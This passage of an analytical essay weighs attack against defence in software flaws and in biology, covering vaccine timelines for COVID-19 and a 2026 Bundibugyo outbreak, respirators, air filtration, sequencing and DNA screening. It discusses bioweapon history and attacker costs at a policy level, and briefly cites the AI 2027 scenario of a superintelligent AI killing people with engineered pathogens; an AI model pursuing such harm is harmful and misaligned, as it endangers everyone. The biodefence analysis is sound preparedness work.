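In their formula, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws while the two sides are searching. Real programs change constantly, so a defender who has found every flaw this year will have more to find next year. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that automated tools will decisively favour defence only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

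Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this as a queue. New flaws appear at random times. The defender takes time to discover each one, then patches them one at a time. Attackers gather around every unpatched flaw and attract others. The average number of times attackers exploit a flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the number of attackers is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

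In Cosandal and colleagues' example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare patching capacity is 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. They then suppose that AI doubles attackers' arrival rate and the defender's discovery and patching rates. Attackers leave at the same rate as before, so their growth rate more than triples, to 0.55. Discovery rises only to 0.50, and the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite because a few flaws stay hidden for very long and attract very many attackers. Attackers do not exploit every flaw endlessly. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the defender cannot patch flaws it has not discovered.

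With these figures, the average becomes infinite once both sides speed up by about two thirds, and no larger equal increase makes it finite again. Equal growth therefore ends up favouring attack, whereas with a fixed stock of flaws it ends up favouring defence. But this result depends on attackers multiplying without limit while a flaw stays open. In another version of the model, attackers lose interest as the flaw gets older, and the average stays finite.

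*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that if new flaws, attacks and patches all come four times as fast, events mostly follow the same course in a quarter of the time. Defenders who only speed up as much as attackers do may therefore not reduce how often attackers succeed.

### Can cheap intelligence cover everything?

Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Paradox*, he argues that superintelligent AI will let defenders cover the whole attack surface, leaving no gap for an attacker, who needs only one. Suppose a system has a large but finite number of attack vectors, and each costs c to cover. Defenders with a budget B can then cover B/c vectors. As intelligence gets cheaper, c falls towards zero, and eventually they can afford to cover every vector.

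He accepts that the argument fails if the number of attack vectors is infinite, or if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot. He also assumes that defenders usually have more money than attackers. That is probably true, but defenders have to divide their money among all the vectors, while an attacker can spend everything on one.

The argument is strongest for software, because a company can copy a patch to millions of machines for almost nothing. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the browser's defects "finite" and thinks defenders can find them all. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can get patches to users quickly.

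Socher also applies it to biology, imagining an AI that models every possible mutation and prepares countermeasures before an outbreak. The weakest premise here is that intelligence accounts for most of the cost of covering a vector. A vaccine has a design cost, which AI may reduce to almost nothing, and a physical cost *m* for testing, manufacturing and delivery. Even if the design cost falls to zero, defenders can cover only B/*m* pathogens. An attacker has physical costs too, but has to produce only one pathogen and cause the first infections.

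Socher takes his figure of about 40,000 viable viruses from an AI agent's analysis. Even if that is right, a $100 billion budget would leave $2.5 million for each virus. At an assumed $5 a dose, that would buy 500,000 doses of each vaccine, with nothing left for testing or delivery, and nobody could take 40,000 vaccines. Defenders could instead store 40,000 designs and manufacture only the vaccine they need. This would be far cheaper, but it would bring back the delay before the first doses.

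## Vaccines against an engineered pathogen

COVID-19 is the best evidence of how long people wait for the first doses of a new vaccine. Defenders facing an engineered pathogen would have to repeat the six steps of 2020: detect the outbreak, design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it, deliver it and persuade people to take it.

### Which steps were slow in 2020

About a month passed between the estimated date of the first COVID-19 case and the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO), according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna then designed its vaccine in 36 hours. Turning that design into a vaccine available to the public took the rest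 of the year.

| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| First batch, up to the first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Small trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and US authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

Design took less than 1% of the 342 days, while testing in people, including the regulator's review, took about 80%. Even so, 342 days was very fast, since the whole process typically takes a decade or more, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that companies saved time by overlapping some trial phases with each other and with animal studies, instead of waiting for each to finish.

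Better design tools would do little to shorten the large trial. Researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then must wait until enough of them catch the disease to reveal a difference between the groups. A trial therefore tends to finish sooner when the outbreak is worse.

Manufacturing was also slow, even though companies started before they had trial results. The American programme aimed to produce 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, the companies had released 63.7 million, about a fifth of the goal (Craven, 2021, *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal*). One factory waited four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, according to FDAnews.

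Delivery depended heavily on where people lived. By February 2021, Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 people, while Pakistan and Bolivia had given fewer than 0.1, according to *How Did We Get Here*. COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines between countries, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people by the end of that year, and the WHO aimed for 40%. Supplies fell short and the world missed both targets. Even so, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated from officially reported deaths that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year.

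The last step is uptake, which depends on trust. Money can provide doses and clinics fairly quickly, but trust takes longer to build. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* points out that a parent has to believe a vaccine is safe and worthwhile before having a child vaccinated. It cites a study that found more than 600 rumours and conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines in 52 countries.

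Vaccine doses probably cost more than vaccine development. In the United States, one federal agency alone awarded more than $10 billion for developing COVID-19 vaccines (*Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*). The government also ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each (*Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*). Moderna received nearly $1 billion for research and up to $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses, or about $15 each (*Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*). By July 2021 the government had ordered 500 million doses from each company, which would cost about $17 billion at those prices.

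### What a delay costs

If cases double every *d* days, an outbreak that starts with N0 cases has grown after *t* days to

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Suppose doctors notice the outbreak when there have been 100 cases, and defenders can do nothing until a vaccine arrives.

| Delay before the vaccine | Cases doubling every 7 days | Cases doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | about 14,000 | about 1,200 |
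| 100 days | about 2 million | about 14,000 |

Growth depends on the delay and the doubling time only through their ratio, *t/d*. Doubling the time cases take to double, from 7 days to 14, has the same effect as halving the delay. Masks, cleaner air or shorter queues in clinics might slow the spread this much, and a faster trial might halve the delay. Doing both reduces 2 million cases to about 1,200.

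Late detection adds to the delay. If doctors notice the outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of 100, it has doubled another 3.3 times, which takes 23 days at the faster rate. That would cancel much of the time vaccine makers have saved by speeding up manufacture.

Even an unusually quick vaccine leaves time for an outbreak to grow a lot. CEPI cites Moderna's update of its COVID-19 vaccine for the omicron variant, which took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval. Regulators already knew that vaccine well, so nine weeks is close to the best case for any new pathogen. If cases doubled every week, 100 cases would become about 51,000 in that time.

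The formula works only early in an outbreak that nobody is slowing down. Another 100 days at the same rate would turn 2 million cases into 40 billion, about five times the number of people on Earth. In practice, growth slows because people avoid each other, health workers isolate the sick, and fewer people are left to infect.

### How many people have to take the vaccine

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Suppose a share *c* of the population takes a vaccine that prevents a share E of infections. Each infected person then infects R × (1 − cE) others on average. The outbreak shrinks once this is below 1, which happens when the coverage *c* is more than

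(1 − 1/R) / E

If R is 3 and the vaccine prevents 90% of infections, 74% of people have to take it to stop the outbreak. If R is 5 and the vaccine prevents 70%, the required coverage is 114%, so the vaccine could not stop the outbreak by itself. Even if everyone took it, each infected person would still infect 1.5 others on average. Other measures would have to reduce R first. If they halved it to 2.5, vaccinating 86% of people would be enough.

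COVID-19 moved from something like the first case towards the second. Early in 2021, when the vaccines blocked most infections, stopping the virus looked feasible. Later variants spread more easily and infected vaccinated people more often. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) compares the pandemic to a simulated attack on a computer system and concludes that humanity failed the test. By the end of 2022, three in four Americans had caught the virus at least once. The paper attributes the relatively modest death toll mainly to the virus not being very lethal.

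Their verdict is fair for infections but too harsh for deaths, since Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths. A vaccine that fails to stop a virus spreading can still keep most of the people who catch it alive. The coverage formula does not measure this benefit, because E includes only protection against infection. However, Brent and colleagues are right to warn against treating COVID-19 as typical, because far more people would have died during the same eleven-month wait for a vaccine if the virus had been much more lethal.

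Vaccination also helps when coverage falls short of the target. If R is 3 and only 60% of people take the vaccine that prevents 90% of infections, R falls to 1.38 and the outbreak continues. But if each round of infection takes a week, the doubling time rises from about four days to fifteen, which gives defenders more time to persuade the remaining people or make more doses.

All this assumes that people mix at random and that health workers vaccinate them at random. Vaccinating the contacts of each infected person, a strategy called ring vaccination, needs far fewer doses, but it works only if health workers can find those contacts before they infect anyone else. A deliberate release could make this harder, because nobody would know at first where the chains of infection began.

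### The 100 Days Mission meets an epidemic

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, called the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Several rich countries had cut their budgets for global health and research in 2025. The United States had closed both Project NextGen, which funded new COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of centres that searched for antiviral drugs.

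The mission was tested four months later, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026. Bundibugyo is a rare relative of the virus behind the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. WHO declared an international emergency two days later, and the outbreak has become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). It shows how the vaccine chain now performs when there is no approved vaccine at the start, although the outbreak is natural and Bundibugyo spreads differently from an airborne virus.

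The early steps in the Bundibugyo emergency were much faster than in the West African epidemic. WHO received its first report less than two weeks after the estimated first case, compared with three months in the earlier epidemic. It declared an emergency 12 days after that report, compared with 138 days (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). The University of Oxford (2026) launched the first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine 57 days into the emergency.

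Much of this speed came from vaccine platforms, which are standard ways of making vaccines in which designers replace only the part that matches the pathogen. They can then reuse factory methods and safety data. Once the Serum Institute of India had the materials for Oxford's vaccine, it needed two weeks to make enough for the first trials. A Rift Valley fever vaccine on the same platform had taken 16 days to make in 2025.

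Vaccine platforms have not made every step faster than in 2020. Moderna gave its first volunteer a Bundibugyo vaccine on 4 August, thirteen weeks after the first report to WHO, compared with eleven weeks for COVID-19.

On day 100 of the emergency, 25 August, both vaccines were still in early safety trials. Tumaini, the trial that tests whether vaccines prevent the disease, gave its first dose on day 162, 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). The vaccine was Ervebo, which regulators had licensed only against the related Zaire virus. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined the trial on day 197, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

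Over half of the confirmed cases so far in the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak came after day 100. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 5,794 cases by 26 August. By 2 December the WHO total had risen to 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths.

These counts also show that the growth formula can be very misleading with the wrong doubling time. After August, the total took about 88 days to double. At that pace, a further 100-day delay roughly doubles the number of cases, but with a seven-day doubling time it would multiply them by about 20,000. Confirmed cases depend on how many people health workers can test, so the true pace may differ. A vaccine that arrives in the seventh month can still prevent many deaths in this epidemic, but it would probably come far too late against an unchecked virus that doubled weekly.

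By the end of November 2026, the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, roughly fifty for every confirmed case, so a shortage of doses does not explain the wait for a proven vaccine. The delays came from other steps. According to CEPI, laboratories had survivors' blood samples and the chemicals for testing them, but were slow to use them because they lacked agreements to move samples across borders. Animal testing capacity was scarce at first. In August, CEPI needed another $128 million in emergency funding to keep its vaccine programme on schedule.

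The decision on Ervebo also took time. WHO's advisers did not favour it in May, but on 31 July they recommended a large trial after new data suggested that it might protect against Bundibugyo, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). By day 100, 70,000 doses had been released from an emergency stockpile. A stockpile can save months, but only if someone already knows whether its contents work against the new virus.

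Delivery may be the hardest part. Tumaini uses a form of ring vaccination, so health workers have to find and follow the contacts of infected people. WHO wants them to follow up 95% of contacts each week, but in the last eight weeks they have managed 79% to 84%. Fighting, poor transport and fear in the affected communities make the work difficult, and a better vaccine design would not remove any of these problems.

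Researchers had also spent more than a decade on vaccines against Bundibugyo's relatives, and CEPI credits that work for much of the speed. Defenders might lack such earlier work against an engineered pathogen. The usual plan is to prepare a few vaccine designs for each family of viruses and adapt them when a new member appears. This is far cheaper than developing a vaccine for every virus, but it helps less if the new pathogen differs greatly from its known relatives.

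### Who has the advantage in biology?

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared attackers and defenders in biology in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). They identified five asymmetries and judged that four favour attack. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises them as follows:

- Speed: a pathogen multiplies after release, while a vaccine has to go through testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
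- Cost: making a dangerous pathogen costs much less than maintaining defences against it.
- Number of threats: there are more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, and an attacker needs only one.
- Tolerance of failure: an attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.
- Access to resources and knowledge: defenders have more money, better facilities and open science, while attackers have to work in secret.

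The last is the only one that favours defence, and Turner expects cheaper biotechnology and AI to weaken it.

Speed is the most convincing of the four advantages for attack, because both COVID-19 and Bundibugyo spread before vaccines against them were available. The number of threats helps attackers less than it seems to, because most of the 1,500 pathogens could not cause a pandemic and defenders can prepare for families of viruses instead of single ones.

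The argument about failure is partly right. An attacker loses little when an experiment fails, but can go to prison when a plot fails. Defence can also partly succeed. The COVID-19 vaccines prevented millions of deaths even though they arrived after the virus had spread around the world.

In Turner's summary, synthesising a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions every year. This comparison understates the cost of an attack because it leaves out the years of failed work, the secrecy, and the chance that a release achieves nothing. It also overstates the cost of defending against an engineered pathogen, since most of that spending protects people from natural disease too. Malone made a similar mistake when he attributed Estonia's whole security budget to a single cyberattack.

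Counting the attacker's failed attempts narrows the cost gap but does not close it. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs $300,000 and defenders spend $10 billion. If every attempt succeeded, the attack-to-defence cost ratio would be 0.00003. If one in a hundred succeeded, the attacker would pay $30 million per success and the ratio would be 0.003. The two sides' costs would be equal only if about one attempt in 33,000 succeeded.

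The corrections matter more for the number of possible attackers, because few of the many people who could raise $300,000 could raise $30 million and keep going through a hundred secret attempts.

A low ratio is also a bad reason to give up on vaccines. CEPI estimates that COVID-19 caused 15 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. Spending $10 billion on vaccines is cheap compared with losses on that scale, even if the vaccines shorten a pandemic by only a few weeks. But when the ratio is low, defenders can't expect to exhaust an attacker's budget by spending more themselves.

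### Why biological attacks have been rare

If attack is so cheap, it is strange that so few people have seriously tried it. Specialists still disagree about the danger. A reading list from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, opens its section on bioterrorism with the question of whether the United States faces such a threat at all.

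The best-known failure is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological weapons. The sect had ample money, its own laboratories and scientifically trained members, but as far as anyone knows, none of those attempts killed anybody. It then turned to chemical weapons and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

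The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people over many years to produce biological weapons in quantity. This shows that a determined state can succeed, but it is little evidence that a small group could easily do the same.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit skill explains much of this record. Tacit skill is what people learn by doing and struggle to write down, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong. A scientist who has published a method may still have to show a visitor how to make it work. Secrecy makes such skill harder to pass on, because it keeps teams apart and discourages people from asking for help.

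The skill barrier still exists but is weaker than when Aum failed. Companies now sell routine services for some work that once needed an expert, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers are studying how AI agents might lower the barrier further. The barrier also doesn't stop people who already have the skill. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and news offices, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial.

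Aum is also only one case. Its failure is good evidence that money and a few scientific degrees are not enough, but not that the tenth or fiftieth such group would fail. If each group had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten succeeded.

The danger to their own side also restrains attackers. *Biosecurity Really* recounts how a secret Soviet weapons facility accidentally released a disease agent in 1979, killing 66 people. That agent did not spread readily from person to person, but a contagious one could spread back to the country that released it.

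This still gives most governments a strong reason not to use contagious weapons, but it does much less to restrain someone who expects to die anyway or wants to kill as many people as possible. Governments also refrain because the world condemns such weapons, but *Biosecurity Really* warns that this norm may be weakening. Russia, North Korea and Syria have used banned chemical weapons against dissidents in recent years without lasting consequences, and experts fear biological weapons could follow.

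The defenders' remaining advantage is their far larger budgets. The United States alone spent billions on COVID-19 vaccines within a year, which no terrorist group could match. But the money mostly came after the virus had spread, when it could no longer make up for the lost time. Larger budgets help only to the extent that governments spend the money before an outbreak, and since 2025 several of them have been spending less. The $128 million that CEPI lacked in August was about a fifteenth of what the US government paid for its first vaccine order from Pfizer.

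## Protection that does not depend on knowing the pathogen

An engineered virus may evade every existing vaccine, but it still has to enter the body to infect someone. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on catastrophic biological risk, bases its defence strategy on this constraint. It considers inhalation the hardest route to block, because people can sterilise water and surfaces but cannot stop breathing. Respirators, filters and germicidal lamps block that route for any airborne microbe. Because these defences do not depend on knowing the pathogen, governments can buy them before an outbreak and people can use them on its first day.

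The RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) shows why the first day matters, using a scenario in which an airborne pathogen kills everyone it infects. The government imposes a strict lockdown after the first death, and 130 days later there is enough vaccine for every American. Infections double every 3.43 days, so by day 79 the pathogen has infected half of the 16 million vital workers who keep power, water, food and hospitals going. The vaccine arrives about seven weeks too late, even though the 100 Days Mission has succeeded.

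### How much a barrier slows an outbreak

Suppose a share *u* of people use protection that cuts both what they breathe out and what they breathe in by a fraction *e*. The average person then emits and inhales only 1 − u × e as much as before, and the reproduction number R becomes

R × (1 − u × e)²

If R is 3 and u × e is 0.5, respirators that filter both inhaled and exhaled air reduce R to 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks. If the respirators have valves that let out unfiltered breath, they filter only inhaled air, so R falls only to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. With filtering in both directions, the outbreak shrinks when u × e exceeds 1 − 1/√R, which is 42% for an R of 3 and 74% for an R of 15, roughly that of measles.

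The formula assumes that people mix at random and that everyone uses protection equally often. If the same people always go without, they catch and spread the disease more than others do. R is then multiplied by 1 − u + u × (1 − e)², which can vary even when u × e stays at 0.5.

| Who uses protection | Cut in each direction (*e*) | R, starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 0.75 |
| The same five people in six | 60% | 0.9 |
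| The same half of the population | 100% | 1.5 |

Mediocre respirators worn by everyone can therefore stop an outbreak that would continue if only half of people wore perfect ones. The outbreak is even harder to stop if people who refuse protection mostly meet each other. Breaks in use also weaken protection. If a third of infections happen over shared meals, where nobody can wear a respirator, R in the first row falls only to 1.5 instead of 0.75.

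Getting people to use barriers is hard even when the supplies are free. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Giving out masks and promoting them raised mask wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by roughly a tenth. Most of the masks were surgical masks, which filter much less than respirators, but the other 58% of people would not have worn a mask just because it filtered better.

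### Respirators

A respirator seals against the face so that air has to pass through a filter. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside divided by the concentration inside, so a respirator with a factor of 100 keeps out 99% of particles. *The Four Pillars* compares the main types over six months of use.

| Type | Price each | Daily cost per wearer | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
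| Surgical mask | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents | below 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents | 10 to 100 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents | 100 to 1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 | about 10,000 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 | about 1 million |

The reusable half-face respirator, a rubbery mask with replaceable filters, is the best value for a long emergency. In tests that simulated work, some models achieved an average protection factor of 200. US regulators credit them with only 10, because they want a figure that nearly every wearer will reach.

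Few people have a reusable respirator. The US government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024, a sixth of what 16 million vital workers would need. Most respirators in stockpiles and in use are disposable, according to the Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*. Reusable models that also filter exhaled breath are fairly new, and Patel and colleagues know of no major model from before 2020.

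### Filtered air

Air cleaning protects everyone in a room, including people who aren't wearing masks. Engineers measure it in equivalent air changes per hour, and a rate of one removes or kills about 63% of the airborne germs in an hour.

Patel and colleagues calculated how much cleaning a workplace would need in addition to respirators. An infected worker's respirator cuts the germs entering the room by a factor P_out, and a healthy worker's respirator cuts the germs inhaled by P_in. Air cleaning removes germs at a rate λ per hour. The three effects multiply, and to keep each worker below one infectious dose over the whole outbreak they must satisfy

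P_in × P_out × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

The figure of 100,000 is deliberately severe. It assumes that each infected person emits 10,000 infectious particles an hour, that one particle is enough to infect, and that an emergency responder spends 100 hours in crowded rooms with one infected person for every ten cubic metres. If respirators provide a factor of 200 in each direction, their combined factor is 40,000, and 2.5 air changes an hour provide the remaining factor of 2.5.

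This result depends heavily on how well the respirators fit. If they achieved only the regulators' factor of 10 in each direction, the same room would need 1,000 air changes an hour, which is impractical. Even meeting the target of one infectious particle on average would still infect about 63% of the workers who faced the worst exposure, because particles arrive at random. Most workers would face far less exposure.

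The equipment is cheap by the standards of biodefence. Patel and colleagues estimate that 16 million respirators would cost the government $400 million if it buys them over several years, or $800 million if it buys them within one. Ten million portable filters, each little more than a box fan with filters taped to it, would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. The respirators and filters together would cost $56 to $113 per vital worker, not counting storage and replacement.

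In *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) estimate that even improvised filters would take about five years to cover critical infrastructure worldwide. Rich regions could finish within a year, but most others would take far longer. People also have to keep the filters running. According to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, purifiers can prevent these infections "only if they're used properly".

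### Germicidal light

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material that microbes need to multiply. Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm eyes and skin, so installers aim them across the top of a room and let air currents carry germs through the beam. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine on an occupied room. Either kind of lamp typically costs several hundred to a few thousand dollars.

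*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie and colleagues, 2022) reports that far-UVC light cut the level of airborne bacteria by 98% in a laboratory test, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. A real building is a much harder test, because people also infect each other at close range and in rooms without lamps. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) installed germicidal lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes. Their main comparison showed no clear fall in respiratory infections, but a secondary analysis showed about 12% fewer infections a week.

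Germicidal light is still mostly at the pilot stage. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) announced facility-wide trials in Winnipeg and British Columbia in October. The device removed up to 99.7% of airborne pathogens in tests at the University of Leeds, and the hospital trials will test whether it also reduces illness.

### Sequencing for unknown pathogens

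Barriers do not help if nobody knows to put them on. An airborne pathogen that caused no symptoms for months could infect most people before a doctor noticed anything. Standard tests look for pathogens on a predefined list, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic fragments in a sample. Software can then flag an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common over time.

In Patel and colleagues' scenario of silent spread, infections double every 1.6 days and reach half the population by day 44. They designed a system to raise the alarm before 1% of people are infected. It would sequence nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day, at about $129 million a year, and aircraft waste from ten major airports, at about $131 million a year, for a total of less than a dollar per American per year.

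These costs are rough estimates. The swab figure is based on 515 million sequence reads a day, but the same study's summary recommends 16 million, which would be much cheaper.

An alarm raised when 1% of the population is infected leaves about nine days before half is. In that time a government would have to check the finding, lock down the country and distribute respirators, even though nobody was visibly ill and it could not tell from the sequence alone how deadly the pathogen was. The political decision may be more likely to fail than the sequencing.

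The United States monitors wastewater and arriving travellers nationally, but mainly for known pathogens. In 2025 Britain announced a system that would sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. It may become the first large system that does not depend on knowing the pathogen. *The Four Pillars* predicts that detection will favour defenders in the long run, because recognising a dangerous pathogen should be easier for an AI that can redesign one. That is plausible, but recognising danger in biology often takes experiments as well as computation.

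### Broad-acting drugs

Some drugs attack machinery that many pathogens share. Remdesivir, for example, blocks the enzyme that many RNA viruses use to copy their genomes, and its maker had tested it against Ebola before COVID-19 appeared. *Early Remdesivir to Prevent Progression to Severe Covid-19 in Outpatients* (Gottlieb et al., 2022) found that a three-day course cut hospital admissions and deaths among high-risk patients by 87%. The drug helped much less once patients were seriously ill in hospital. The three-day course costs $1,560 at the 2020 government price of $390 a vial, and a nurse has to give it by infusion.

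*The Four Pillars* suggests that every self-replicating organism must contain complex machinery that a simpler molecule could block. Defenders could mass-produce that molecule, but attackers could not use similar molecules to cause a global catastrophe, because the molecules do not copy themselves. Human cells also contain complex machinery, however, so a molecule that stops the pathogen may poison the patient. Finding and testing the right molecule would also bring back much of the delay that makes vaccines late. No existing drug works against every virus, let alone every pathogen, so this is the least developed of the five measures.

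### Prevention at a bottleneck

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens. A limited number of companies do this screening, and the public does not have to do anything. Screening cannot stop a natural outbreak or an attacker who already has a pathogen, so barriers are still needed alongside it.

American rules on screening are still incomplete. In 2024 the government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In 2025 the White House ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, but it had not appeared by February 2026. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough as novel organisms become easier to design.

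In August 2026, RAND published a report on defence in depth that combines such measures. According to Axios, it recommends nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, restrict the materials for a weapon, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, wants tiered access to the biological datasets most susceptible to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still use them. Most such data are now public, and restricting them could slow medical research.

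The RAND report also counts public health preparedness as deterrence, because an attack that is likely to fail is less worth attempting. The title of *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea. Unlike a threat of punishment, preparedness could deter even an attacker who expects to die, provided he cares whether the attack works. He must also know about the defences and believe in them, and a stockpile of uncertain size may not convince him.

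### Can defence win in biology?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with pathogens that first spread silently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a leading advocate of defensive acceleration, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He expects widespread sequencing to make silent spread very difficult.

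He estimates that better air might cut transmission fourfold, people learning at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a stronger immune response in the airways might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce R by a factor of 18, enough to bring an R of 15 down to 0.83, at which point the disease would die out.

The factors are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If they were 2, 1.5 and 1.2, R would fall by a factor of only 3.6. That would stop a disease with an R of 3 but leave one with an R of 15 at about 4.2. The threefold cut is probably the least certain, because it requires constant testing on a scale that does not exist and requires people to stay at home after a sensor alert.

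Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He supports early detection, air purification and better protective equipment, but expects them to help only modestly. Like RAND, he stresses that pathogens spread by themselves while defenders have to organise a response. He thinks technology could eventually shift the balance towards defence. Until then, he expects the main defence to be safeguards that prevent attacks, including safeguards on AI models.

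Amodei's argument is very strong when the defence is a vaccine and weaker when it is a filter that is already running when the pathogen arrives. Stockpiled respirators fall in between, because someone still has to deliver and fit them. The disagreement between Amodei and Buterin therefore depends largely on how much protection people install in advance. Amodei is right about what defenders have built so far, though they could build the protection Buterin describes.

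The cost comparison also improves, though defence still costs more than attack. In the earlier illustration, an attacker paid $30 million per success and defenders spent $10 billion, a ratio of 0.003. If defenders instead spend $900 million to $1.8 billion on respirators and filters for vital workers, the ratio rises to between 0.017 and 0.033. More importantly, an attacker can no longer multiply the defenders' costs just by switching to another airborne microbe.

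Patel and colleagues also consider a microbe that multiplies in the environment and infects people from there, which could defeat much of this protection. Respirators could not filter the microbe at its source, because it would come from soil and dust rather than from other people, and staying away from each other would not keep people safe. They would need sealed suits and buildings supplied with filtered air. Patel and colleagues recommend only prototypes and basic research for this scenario, which suggests that a defence is far off.

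### Making the defences work

Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that "the tool isn't the defence", because even a tool that favours defence helps only if defenders use it. He accepts RAND's view that biology favours attack, but thinks that detection tools, and forensic tools for tracing a pathogen to its source, favour defence because they don't help attackers. He wants developers to check that defenders need a tool, let them try early versions, and run randomised trials to measure whether it improves their work.

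Patel and colleagues propose tests of this kind. One would give respirators to untrained workers and measure the protection they actually get. Another would equip some isolated military bases but not others and compare outbreaks of common respiratory infections. If the barriers failed against these infections, they would surely fail against a worse pathogen, though success would not prove that they would stop one. Until somebody runs such trials, the assumption of near-perfect use is the weakest part of the RAND calculation.

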